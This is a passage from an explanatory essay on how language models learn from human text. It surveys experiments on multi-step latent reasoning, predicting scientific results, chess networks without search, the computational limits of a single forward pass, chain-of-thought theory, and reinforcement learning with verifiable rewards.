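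For the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 groups and made each expert more accurate on some groups than on others. Overall, an expert knew only 1% of the facts in one version and 10% in another. An expert whose accuracy on a group was $s$ included a fact from that group in a paragraph with probability

$$p=\alpha s+(1-\alpha).$$

At $\alpha=1$, experts never write about groups on which they are always wrong. At $\alpha=0.8$, the lowest value in the experiment, they include facts about those groups 20% of the time, compared with 100% for facts they always get right. Accuracy rose with $\alpha$, and with enough experts the model became almost perfect in both versions.

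This experiment shows that a model can combine the knowledge of many narrow specialists, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from selection alone. Abreu and colleagues introduce selection as the remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, yet they don't state that the simulated experts shared their errors. If the errors were separate, as in the voting experiment, choosing the most likely answer would also have removed many of them. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1 also describe people who keep quite strictly to what they know, and people writing on the web may be less strict.

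The last experiment tested questions that no single expert could answer. Each expert knew one group of facts and wrote nothing false. Answering a question such as which award a film's screenwriter received takes two steps, identifying the screenwriter and then finding the award. In each of the roughly 65,000 test questions, the two facts belonged to different experts. The training text contained the separate facts and up to 80,000 two-step sentences, each combining two facts known to the same expert. For this harder task, the researchers used a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2.

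| Method | Correct answers to two-step questions that no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Baseline: most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Training on all 80,000 two-step sentences | 34% |
| The same, with the separate facts worded in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate name first | over 60% |

The model knew the separate facts almost perfectly, so its score of 34% means it usually failed to combine them. Some of its right answers may have come from the shortcut in the first row, which needs no combining. Rewording the two-step sentences made no difference. Writing out the screenwriter's name helped most because it splits the question into two simpler ones, each of which some expert could answer.

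Abreu and colleagues explain the combining by a preference for simple solutions. A network could memorize each of the $|D|$ two-step sentences in its training data, or it could store the $|F^{(1)}|$ separate facts once and look up two in a row. If $\kappa$ is the fixed cost of doing two lookups, the second solution is at least as simple when

$$|D|\ge |F^{(1)}|+\kappa.$$

This fits the finding that accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added two-step sentences. But 80,000 is already well above 54,500, so unless $\kappa$ is very large, the argument implies that the network should have learned a general method of combining facts. The real network reached only 34% accuracy.

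### Facts that a model learned separately

Other tests of two-step questions range from complete failure to success, and the difference seems to depend on how the model learned the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about married couples and the cities where they were born. The models learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. When they had to say where Russ's spouse was born without writing out the intermediate step, they did no better than chance, although the training included 450 other couples with both steps worked out. They usually succeeded when they could write out the intermediate step.

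The same models could answer directly if both facts had appeared in the same training document. They could also do so if only one fact was invented and they had learned the other in their original training. For example, a model taught the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial tests can make models look less capable than they are. Tests with real facts can overstate models' ability, because the two-step answer may already appear in the training text.

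Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on the order of the layers. They trained an eight-layer network from scratch on made-up facts. When the network combined two facts, its lower layers looked up the first, such as the name of Russ's spouse, and its upper layers looked up the second. But when a fact had appeared in training only in isolation, the lower layers looked it up and the upper layers only turned the result into an output. The network could therefore use a fact as the second step only if that fact had already served as a second step in other training examples. When the researchers made the upper and lower halves share parameters, so that the network ran the same layers twice, it could combine facts of every kind in the test.

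If larger models work the same way, the explanation fits the other results. People mention the creator of Python in many contexts, so the upper layers have probably learned that fact in a form they can use. Abreu and colleagues' two-step sentences would have had a similar effect on some of their invented facts. Combining would be most valuable for a discovery that only one specialist has described, in one paper, but a single forward pass may also be least likely to combine such a discovery with other facts.

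Combining many weak clues is a different task from chaining two facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 further on sentences that each gave the approximate distance between "City 50337" and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. City 50337 was Paris, but no document identified it. One distance places the city on a circle around the known one. A second usually leaves two possible points, and a third rules one out.

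The models named such a city correctly 56% of the time, averaged over five cities, without writing out any reasoning. When asked about the local food, they gave the right answer a probability of 57% against alternatives from neighbouring countries. The food question takes two steps, but the second uses ordinary knowledge about countries, and models also succeeded at this kind of combination in experiments by Balesni and colleagues.

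In another test, the models were trained on documents that each showed a single coin flip, and had to tell whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Doing this with 90% confidence requires at least 122 flips. Judging by the probabilities they gave to the two answers, 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4 identified the right coin. So training can combine evidence from more than a hundred documents, even when each contains very little.

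GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when Treutlein and colleagues put the documents in its context, up to 200 at once, than when they trained it on them. It again answered without written-out reasoning, and going from 10 documents to 200 made little difference. A long context therefore gives a model only a potential advantage over an inattentive reader.

These experiments show that models can draw inferences across documents, but they don't compare the models with people. A person could also find Paris from the same distances, using a globe and a piece of string. The researchers also describe the ability as unreliable, and their training data contained only relevant clues, whereas on the web such clues are scattered among vast amounts of unrelated text.

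### Predicting the results of real experiments

Science provides a more realistic test, because nobody can read all the papers relevant to a new experiment. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a set of 200 questions based on summaries of neuroscience articles from 2023. Each question shows the real summary and a version in which a neuroscientist changed the result, for instance from "decreases" to "increases", but kept the background and methods the same. People had to pick the real summary. For a language model, the researchers measured the perplexity of both versions and counted the one with lower perplexity as its choice.

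The models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%. Even experts in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on a question were right only 66.2% of the time. Base models did better than versions later trained as assistants, so the advantage here comes from text prediction.

The models' performance also depended on using the whole summary. They did much worse when they got only the sentences with the altered results, and worse when the researchers mixed in sentences from other summaries in the same subfield. Memorization seems an unlikely explanation, because the models showed no sign of having memorized the test summaries and did no better on articles from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online before the models' training ended.

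There are still two reasons for caution. First, researchers write the background of a summary after they know the result, so it may contain hints that someone planning the experiment wouldn't have. The experts saw the same hints, so the comparison is fair, but the test may measure sensitivity to how scientists write as well as knowledge of the brain. Second, the study compared the models with individual experts. If the experts' errors were independent and all questions equally hard, Condorcet's formula implies that a majority vote of 11 experts would score about 82%, as much as the models. Real votes would gain less, because some questions mislead most experts. Even so, the study doesn't establish that the models contain more knowledge than the field has collectively.

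Later work suggests that much of this ability comes from patterns in the specialist literature. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, trained a small GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) solely on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022. It scored 63%, about the same as the experts. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models also did well on BrainBench after training on text in reverse order, which no person could easily learn from. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between the two directions. It also found only a weak correlation, of 0.10 to 0.12, between the questions that were hard for these models and those that were hard for people, so the models did not learn a close copy of an expert's judgement.

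Results outside neuroscience are less impressive. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell which of two research ideas would work better. Without special training, leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that retrieved relevant papers.

For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) collected 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers that appeared after March 2025. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others required a number or a description of the result. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. The best models did slightly better than the experts, but their lead was much smaller than BrainBench suggests.

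Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, since guessing gets 50% on BrainBench. If test-takers guess whenever they don't know the answer, the BrainBench scores corrected for guessing are about 63% for the models and 27% for the experts. The experts' 27% is not far from their 20% on SciPredict, so the difference between the two tests is much larger for the models. The tests differ too much in field and question format to identify the cause. It may be easier for a model to recognize a plausible result than to produce one. Another possible cause is that SciPredict questioned assistants in words, while BrainBench used the models' probabilities directly, a method Luo and colleagues consider more reliable.

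Sehwag and colleagues also found that giving models background knowledge chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 points, while background that the models wrote for themselves often lowered it. The models had presumably trained on much of the relevant literature, so part of the problem was selecting what mattered. The models were also poor at judging which outcomes they could predict. Experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, no matter how predictable they rated the outcome.

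## What follows from predicting slow human thought with a fixed amount of computation?

Someone who spends eight hours on a 500-word summary of her research takes about 58 seconds per word. Much of that time goes into drafts she deletes, figures she looks up and calculations on other sheets of paper, and the summary shows none of it. A language model trained on the summary gets one forward pass to predict each token.

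Yudkowsky also pointed out this mismatch, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from it. It may force a model to learn faster methods than the writers used, or the model may learn only to imitate their work superficially because it has no time to do it.

### The computation behind one token

For each token, a network does about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter it uses, so a model that uses 27 billion parameters does about 54 billion operations per token. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, which reduces the number of operations. Attention, through which each layer draws on earlier tokens, adds computation in proportion to the length of the context. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how hard the token is to predict, so in contexts of equal length, the last word of "once upon a time" gets as much as a token that gives the result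 of a ten-year clinical trial.

Most of these operations run side by side. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated an upper limit on how many have to run one after another. They break the computation into operations on at most two numbers and count the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding four numbers has a length of 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their totals. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the limit is

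$$11{,}322+20\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context. At the model's maximum context this comes to 11,662, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. So the 54 billion operations form a chain of fewer than 12,000.

Earlier tokens don't lengthen this chain of steps much, although the network has processed each of them. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a layer can read only what the layer below it computed for the earlier tokens, so a longer text lets the network do more work in parallel but adds hardly any sequential steps. To get a longer chain, the model has to output a token and read it back in the next pass. In training, it reads tokens from the human text instead. The model can therefore predict the result of a calculation in small steps if the writer put her working on the page, but has to get from question to result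 in one pass if she did it on scrap paper.

### The argument from compression

Suppose a tax adviser works on a client's case for ten minutes and then writes "You owe £4,180." The higher the probability a model gives that figure, the lower its loss, whatever method it uses. The model can't do ten minutes of work in one pass, so training favours any shorter method that gives the same result, such as recognizing the type of case and applying the one rule that decides it. If training produces such a method, the model gets the figure in one pass, while the adviser needed ten minutes.

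Someone can then give the model a harder case and let it use many passes. Each pass can do work that would take the adviser minutes, so after a few hundred passes the model may have got further than she would in a week. The model's lack of time then becomes an advantage, because the adviser can't speed up her own thinking in a comparable way.

The argument holds only if the shortcut exists and training finds it. The loss guarantees neither, as the earlier examples of factoring and hash functions show.

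Without a shortcut, the model can still lower its loss by learning what such figures look like. It might learn, for example, that bills for clients of this kind usually fall between £3,000 and £6,000 and end in a zero. A figure produced this way would look like the adviser's but be wrong nearly every time, so the model would do worse than the adviser on such cases. Lowering the temperature wouldn't help, because the model would give the right figure no more probability than hundreds of others.

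### What a fixed number of layers rules out

The pessimistic argument has mathematical support. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a single pass of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, is equivalent to a computation with a fixed number of stages, however long the input is. Each stage can do an enormous amount of work in parallel, including counting, but the transformer can't add stages for harder inputs. If some problems can't be broken up this way, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer can reliably solve large systems of linear equations or large planning problems in one pass.

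Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their proof applies only to sufficiently large inputs, so a network might solve small cases easily, and that it doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. The proof also doesn't specify how large an input must be, which matters a good deal for a claim about tax bills.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) quantifies how much parallel computation can shorten a sequential task. Suppose someone rearranges five cups 100 times and asks where each cup has ended up. A person would follow the cups through all 100 rearrangements in order. But a computer could combine the first and second rearrangements into one, the third and fourth into another, and so on, all at the same time, and then keep combining the results in pairs until one remains. Each round doubles the number of rearrangements that each result covers, so $n$ rearrangements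 need only about $\log_2 n$ rounds, which is seven rounds for 100 rearrangements.

Merrill and Sabharwal used constructions of this kind to prove that 32 layers are enough for problems like the cups with up to 107 steps, and 80 layers for up to about 440,000. They also showed that 32 layers can tell whether a route connects two points in a network of 128 points, and that 80 layers can do so for about 2.1 billion points. A fixed depth is therefore a much weaker restriction than it sounds, at least for problems that can be divided up like this.

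These are limits on what a network could do with ideal parameters, and trained networks do less. He and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem that uses 60 of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The networks received the correct running result at every position in training, so they didn't lack feedback. A two-layer network could follow about the first 8 rearrangements, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. Doubling the number of layers nearly quadrupled the number of steps, but each network still lost track beyond some point.

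Two easier problems in the same study, also with 60 possible results each, bear on the premise about shortcuts. One works like a dial with 60 positions, where the order of the turns doesn't matter, and the trained networks solved it perfectly for 128 turns. In the other, the order matters somewhat, but a fixed number of layers is still enough in theory for any length. On the second problem, the trained networks got only a quarter of the answers right, because they had learned the part that can be solved by counting and were guessing the rest. Training therefore failed to find a shortcut that existed, even though the training data rewarded it at every step.

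### Strong chess without search

The best evidence for the compression argument comes from chess. Engines such as Stockfish get much of their strength from search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network could learn to reach similar judgements without search.

Researchers took the positions from 10 million games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. A transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters then learned to predict the estimates. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest prediction, without examining the opponent's possible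 replies.

This player reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done so by memorizing positions, because almost every game soon reaches a new one. The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles in the researchers' test, though only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data.

The table compares it with its teacher and with Leela Chess Zero, the engine that learned by playing against itself. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs and aren't on the same scale as ratings from games against people.

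| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela's move-choosing network, no search | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with a search of 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

The network plays far better than nearly all people, but it is about 400 points weaker than Stockfish, which it learned from. So it learned a shortcut to most, but not all, of what Stockfish's search achieves. The two rows for Leela support the last step of the compression argument, because a program that can make a good judgement in one pass gains more than 500 points when it can make many such judgements and compare the results.

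The rating of 2895 probably overstates the network's strength somewhat. Against other programs on Lichess it was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would continue, that ratings among people and among programs may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had help from Stockfish when its five best moves all seemed practically certain to win. Stockfish could confirm this and choose the move, because the network had no memory of its plan and sometimes moved aimlessly in winning positions.

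More layers might not close the gap with Stockfish. In smaller experiments that kept the number of parameters the same, networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of the puzzles, while those with two or four layers did much worse. A shortcut also doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of computation. The network avoids a long sequence of steps by doing a great deal of computation in parallel, and Ruoss and colleagues call their networks impractically slow for computer chess tournaments.

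Other chess networks do well with a single pass per move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a 15-layer network from the Leela project, and describes it as playing at grandmaster level with no search. The paper also reports that BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2100, though five games against one opponent is little evidence of grandmaster strength.

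*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example of such a network recognizing a fortress, a set-up for the weaker side that the stronger side can never break through. Looking ahead move by move is a poor way to detect a fortress, because no breakthrough appears however far one looks. A Leela network with about 240 million parameters found the only move that held the draw and judged the position correctly. In a case like this, recognizing a pattern can replace a search of almost any length.

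A language model doesn't necessarily do better by reasoning in words. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), no language model was known by April 2026 to have reached competition level in chess this way.

### Learning from strong players' moves

For a model of human text, whether a network can find such shortcuts in what people did matters more than whether it can learn them from engines like Stockfish and Leela. The weak-player models described earlier don't settle this, because the players they learned from probably lost most of their games through blunders rather than for lack of deep calculation. Players rated 2500 do calculate deeply, and a network trained only on their moves has no record of the calculation.

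In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer called Allie entirely on human games. Allie takes the players' ratings as input and predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win. Several versions played a total of 7,483 games against 2,412 people online. The researchers wanted Allie to match its opponent's level, so perfect results in the two columns below would have been 1100 and 2500.

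| How Allie chose its move | Performance against players rated 1100 | Performance against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the predicted probabilities | 1134 | 2136 |
| Most likely move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Standard search | 1180 | 2318 |
| More search where a person would think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

Choosing the most likely move raised Allie's performance by 665 points against weak players but by only 124 against strong ones. Random mistakes evidently account for much less of Allie's weakness against strong players. Even when it chose the most likely move, Allie lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400.

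Adding search to Allie closed the gap. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues credit *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) with showing that search makes a network trained on human games stronger. In Allie, the search used only the move probabilities and predicted results that the network had learned from people. The two versions with search used the same total computation, but the one that concentrated it on positions where people think for a long time performed 210 points better against the strongest group. This suggests that Allie had learned most of what it needed from the games but lacked the computation to work out particular positions. Even with search, it only drew level with those players, which is less than the compression argument implies.

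There are shortcuts for playing chess at this level in a single pass, but Allie didn't learn them. BT4 is evidence that a single pass is enough, and so is Ruoss and colleagues' network, allowing for its 30 passes per move.

The training data may explain the difference. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on a careful estimate for every legal move in each position. A human game records only one move per position, chosen by someone who may have been wrong, and gives no direct information about the moves the player considered and rejected. When they trained a small network only to predict Stockfish's top move, it solved 65.7% of the puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one trained on estimates for all moves. Most of that gap seems to come from the amount of data, since it largely disappeared when both kinds of network had the same number of examples. The comparison with Allie also isn't exact,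 because Allie had to predict players of every level.

Human writing resembles Allie's data more than Stockfish's. The adviser's letter gives one figure, without a score for each figure she could have written. A model may therefore need many more examples to find a shortcut in text than it would if a teacher graded every alternative.

### Answers without written-out reasoning

Researchers can test how much thinking current language models have compressed by making them answer immediately. In experiments by Balesni and colleagues, models that had to answer immediately failed to combine two newly learned facts. Models can more easily combine facts they learned in their original training, and newer models are much better at this.

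Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) GPT-4 answered about 10% of these two-step questions correctly and 4% of three-step ones. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the test, got 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. People who knew the facts would need only a few seconds to answer such questions, so even the best model's results fall far short of doing ten minutes of human work in one pass.

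The number of layers doesn't seem to cause the limit at four steps. Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 lists of all the facts it might need, and repeated the lists and the question. Still without writing anything first, it answered all the two- and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step questions correctly. The network can evidently do four lookups in sequence when the facts are in the prompt. Recalling each fact from its parameters at the right stage of the pass may be harder, which would fit the previous section's explanation that the upper layers can't access facts stored in the lower ones.

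Meaningless text can help too. When Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. He and colleagues point out that such filler adds parallel computation but no further sequential steps, so some of the earlier failures must have had a cause other than too few steps. Consistent with this, models were better at adding up several separate facts than at following a chain of the same number of facts.

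Gemini's results are less certain than the others because Greenblatt couldn't turn off its reasoning. He wrote the start of its answers and counted any reply that included reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

Results are similar for mathematics problems that take people minutes. He et al. let four open models reason about MATH-500, a set of competition problems, then replaced the reasoning with filler and required an answer. The models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, and the largest solved the most. These problems have been public for years, so the models may have memorized some of the answers. Reasoning raised each model's score by between 52 and 60 percentage points, and this gain didn't shrink as the models got larger.

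Models with up to 32 billion parameters scored at most 3% without reasoning when the cup problem was worded as a series of rotations of an object, even with only four rotations. They did just as badly on the version that works like a dial. An eight-layer network trained for the cup problem can follow about 110 steps, so four steps can't be too many for models of this size. The models presumably never had enough training on such problems to develop the shortcut.

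*What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) examines Jev, a commercial model that always works in one pass. Jev reads a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The paper measures how much thinking a decision takes by counting the tokens that another model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote before it answered correctly. Jev was right 99% of the time on decisions that took Qwen fewer than 250 tokens, and 50% on those that took more than 4,000. It was right on 97.5% of the decisions that Qwen could also make in one pass, and on 74% of those Qwen could not. The second group has only 92 items, and because they were grouped by Qwen's failure in one pass, some may be difficult for reasons other than the amount of thinking they need.

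A controlled test in the same paper suggests that difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of steps. Jev read a log in which people joined and left projects and had to name the projects one person belonged to at the end. After 16 changes, it was right between 53% and 80% of the time. When the researchers deleted everyone else's entries, it was right every time, so 16 changes aren't too many for one pass. They then replaced the other people's entries with ordinary essay text, with the person's own entries together at the end. Jev still scored 99%, so its difficulty was in keeping similar records apart.

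Yang and colleagues also tested whether a network that has learned to reason in writing makes better decisions in one pass. They trained two versions of an open model similar to Jev, one from a base model and one from a model that normally reasons before it answers. The two versions scored practically the same on the real decisions. Learning to work through a problem in writing apparently didn't enable the second network to do the same work in one pass.

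All these language models had more training after learning to predict text, so their scores don't isolate what text prediction produces. The scores still give a rough idea of how much thinking a model that can also answer at length can do in one pass.

### Networks that repeat their layers

The amount of computation per token doesn't have to be fixed. Some networks run the same block of layers several times before outputting a token, and can repeat it more times when the input is longer. In Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 analysis, a single set of layers can solve the cup problem for inputs of any length if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the length. If a network writes out steps instead, the number of steps has to grow faster than that. Their experiments on problems of this kind agree fairly closely with the theory, but don't show how much a large language model would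 gain from this.

Repetition might also help with recall, as it did for the small network in the previous section that had learned made-up facts.

He and colleagues show that a network whose number of repetitions is fixed in advance runs into the same limit as ordinary layers once the input is long enough. That limit can be much further away, though. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on sequential steps for a model that drafts a passage and revises it over many passes. Counting all the revisions, the limit is 608,016 steps, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding Gemma model that writes one token at a time. These figures describe the longest chain of steps that each design allows, and neither model necessarily makes good use of it.

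### When the fixed budget helps and when it hinders

A fixed amount of computation is most likely to help with work that people do slowly but that follows the same patterns across many cases. If thousands of letters from tax advisers apply the same few rules, learning to recognize any one of those rules lowers the network's loss on many letters. Chess positions also share patterns to a surprising degree. The work also has to be divisible into parts that can be done in parallel, as with the cups, and a partly correct method has to predict better than no method.

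A fixed amount of computation hinders a model when the writer reached a result through a long series of steps specific to the case. An adviser who spends several days working through the accounts of one unusual company may record only a final figure, which no general rule would have produced. Many strong chess moves probably also depend on such steps, which would explain why Allie needed search to match the players who made them.

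Some of a writer's time goes into finding information that thought alone can't supply, and no amount of computation can replace that time. For example, a historian might spend an afternoon in an archive before writing that a letter was dated 14 May. A model that hasn't seen the letter, or any other mention of it, can only spread its probability over plausible dates. Training still rewards it for expecting a definite date at that point in the sentence, so when it writes such a sentence itself, it is likely to give an exact date without any evidence for it.

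## What changes when a model can reason before it answers?

A language model can write intermediate steps before its answer, much as a tax adviser works out a bill on scratch paper before telling the client the total. This helps because each forward pass can build on the steps already written. For Gemma 3 27B, writing out 1,000 tokens of reasoning raises the limit on sequential operations from fewer than 12,000 to more than 11 million.

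### One problem, solved both ways

Start with 3, square it, and keep the remainder after dividing by 187. After six rounds of this, the result is 103:

$$3\to 9\to 81\to 16\to 69\to 86\to 103.$$

A model that writes out every result needs only one squaring and one division per step. There are only 187 possible remainders, so it could even memorize the steps, like a multiplication table.

A model that has to answer "103" immediately must either do all six squarings in one pass or have memorized what six squarings do to each starting number. Memorizing would require another table for seven squarings, and new tables for every other divisor. For very large divisors, the tables would be too large to store. If such a divisor is the product of two secret primes, nobody knows a method much faster than doing all the squarings in order. Cryptographers use this to make puzzles that take a predictable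 time to solve.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li and colleagues tested transformers on repeated squaring, among other problems. Writing out the steps made the transformers far more accurate, especially those with few layers. The researchers also proved that without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits for each internal number can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. This class excludes even the problem of deciding whether a long string of digits contains an odd or an even number of ones.

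With $T$ written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size $T$ can solve, if its internal vectors grow slightly with input length. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, such as "and", "or" and "not". Roughly, the model uses one token per gate. It looks up the tokens that hold the gate's inputs, does the operation, and writes down the result for later passes.

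*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of reasoning steps affects which problems a transformer can solve. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes the result, if the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists usually treat as solvable in a reasonable time. With no limit on the steps, transformers can carry out any computation that a computer can, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

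These theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training on human text will find them. A base model has to learn from its sources which steps to write.

### The thinking that published text leaves out

Most published text gives only conclusions, and even the worked solutions in textbooks and on mathematics forums usually omit the attempts that failed.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat web text as the compressed outcome of a longer thought process and try to reconstruct that process for training. If $X$ is a passage and $Z$ is the thinking behind it, the probability of the passage is

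$$p(X)=\sum_Z p(Z)\,p(X\mid Z).$$

The model may assign the adviser's figure almost no probability when predicting it in one pass, but a high probability once $Z$ contains the right calculation. Good reconstructed thoughts therefore make the text easier to predict, so they can be told from bad ones without an answer key by how much they help the prediction.

In their first experiment, Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, add the background knowledge and reasoning that seemed to be missing between passages of mathematical web pages. They then continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the expanded pages. It scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7% after training on the original pages. It scored 19.4% when GPT-4o-mini only paraphrased the pages in a step-by-step style, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on reconstructing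 the missing thoughts. In both cases a stronger model rewrote the text and may have passed on some of its ability.

A second experiment largely removed the teacher. After a small amount of initial supervision, the model wrote its own thoughts for the pages, trained on the result, and then wrote better thoughts for the next round. Its text predictions and MATH scores both improved over three rounds, and it gained more when it could generate several candidate thoughts for each passage. This is better evidence that models can learn more from human text than they do in ordinary training.

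Quiet-STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2024, had a similar aim and used reinforcement learning. Ruan and colleagues describe it as teaching a model useful "thought tokens" from general text, with no outside reward. In reinforcement pre-training, introduced in 2025, the model reasons before it predicts the next token of ordinary text and receives a reward if the prediction is correct.

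All these methods still train the model to predict human text. They reward reasoning that helps it predict a pupil's wrong answer, such as 52 − 17 = 45, as much as reasoning that helps it predict another pupil's correct answer, 35. Reconstructed thoughts can give the model more time to think, but the training doesn't teach it to leave out people's mistakes.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter model that had read only 4 billion tokens, less than a tenth of its planned training text. Instead of training it further to predict text, they rewarded it for reaching correct answers to mathematics problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from about 2% to about 18%, although it never saw a written solution during this stage. Some runs this early in training didn't improve at all. Because the reward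 came from an answer key, the improvement in the successful runs wasn't a result of text prediction alone.

### Reinforcement learning with an answer key

Developers of current reasoning models rely heavily on this kind of training, which they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, often eight or sixteen, and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. A standard version called GRPO gives attempt $i$ the weight

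$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of these rewards over all the attempts at the problem, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problems that are furthest beyond its reach.

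Reinforcement learning may only increase the frequency of answers that the base model could already give. If so, much of a reasoning model's ability would still come from text prediction.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

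$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 5% of its attempts and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90% of its attempts but never solves B.

| Model | Average score with one attempt | Average score with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened across several families of models, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On a set of problems called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts.

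Some of these successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model rarely solved, it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24. The base model also gave high probability to the reasoning its trained version wrote, though they tested this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger model, did raise scores however many attempts the model was given.

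Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, didn't add fundamentally new reasoning. But a model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts can solve it only in a weak sense. Someone who asks it 256 times and gets five right answers still has to recognize them, and choosing the most common answer won't help if a wrong one comes up more often. When a model and its sources are compared by average score, raising the model's success rate from 5% to 90% could take it past the best of them.

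### Sharpening without further training

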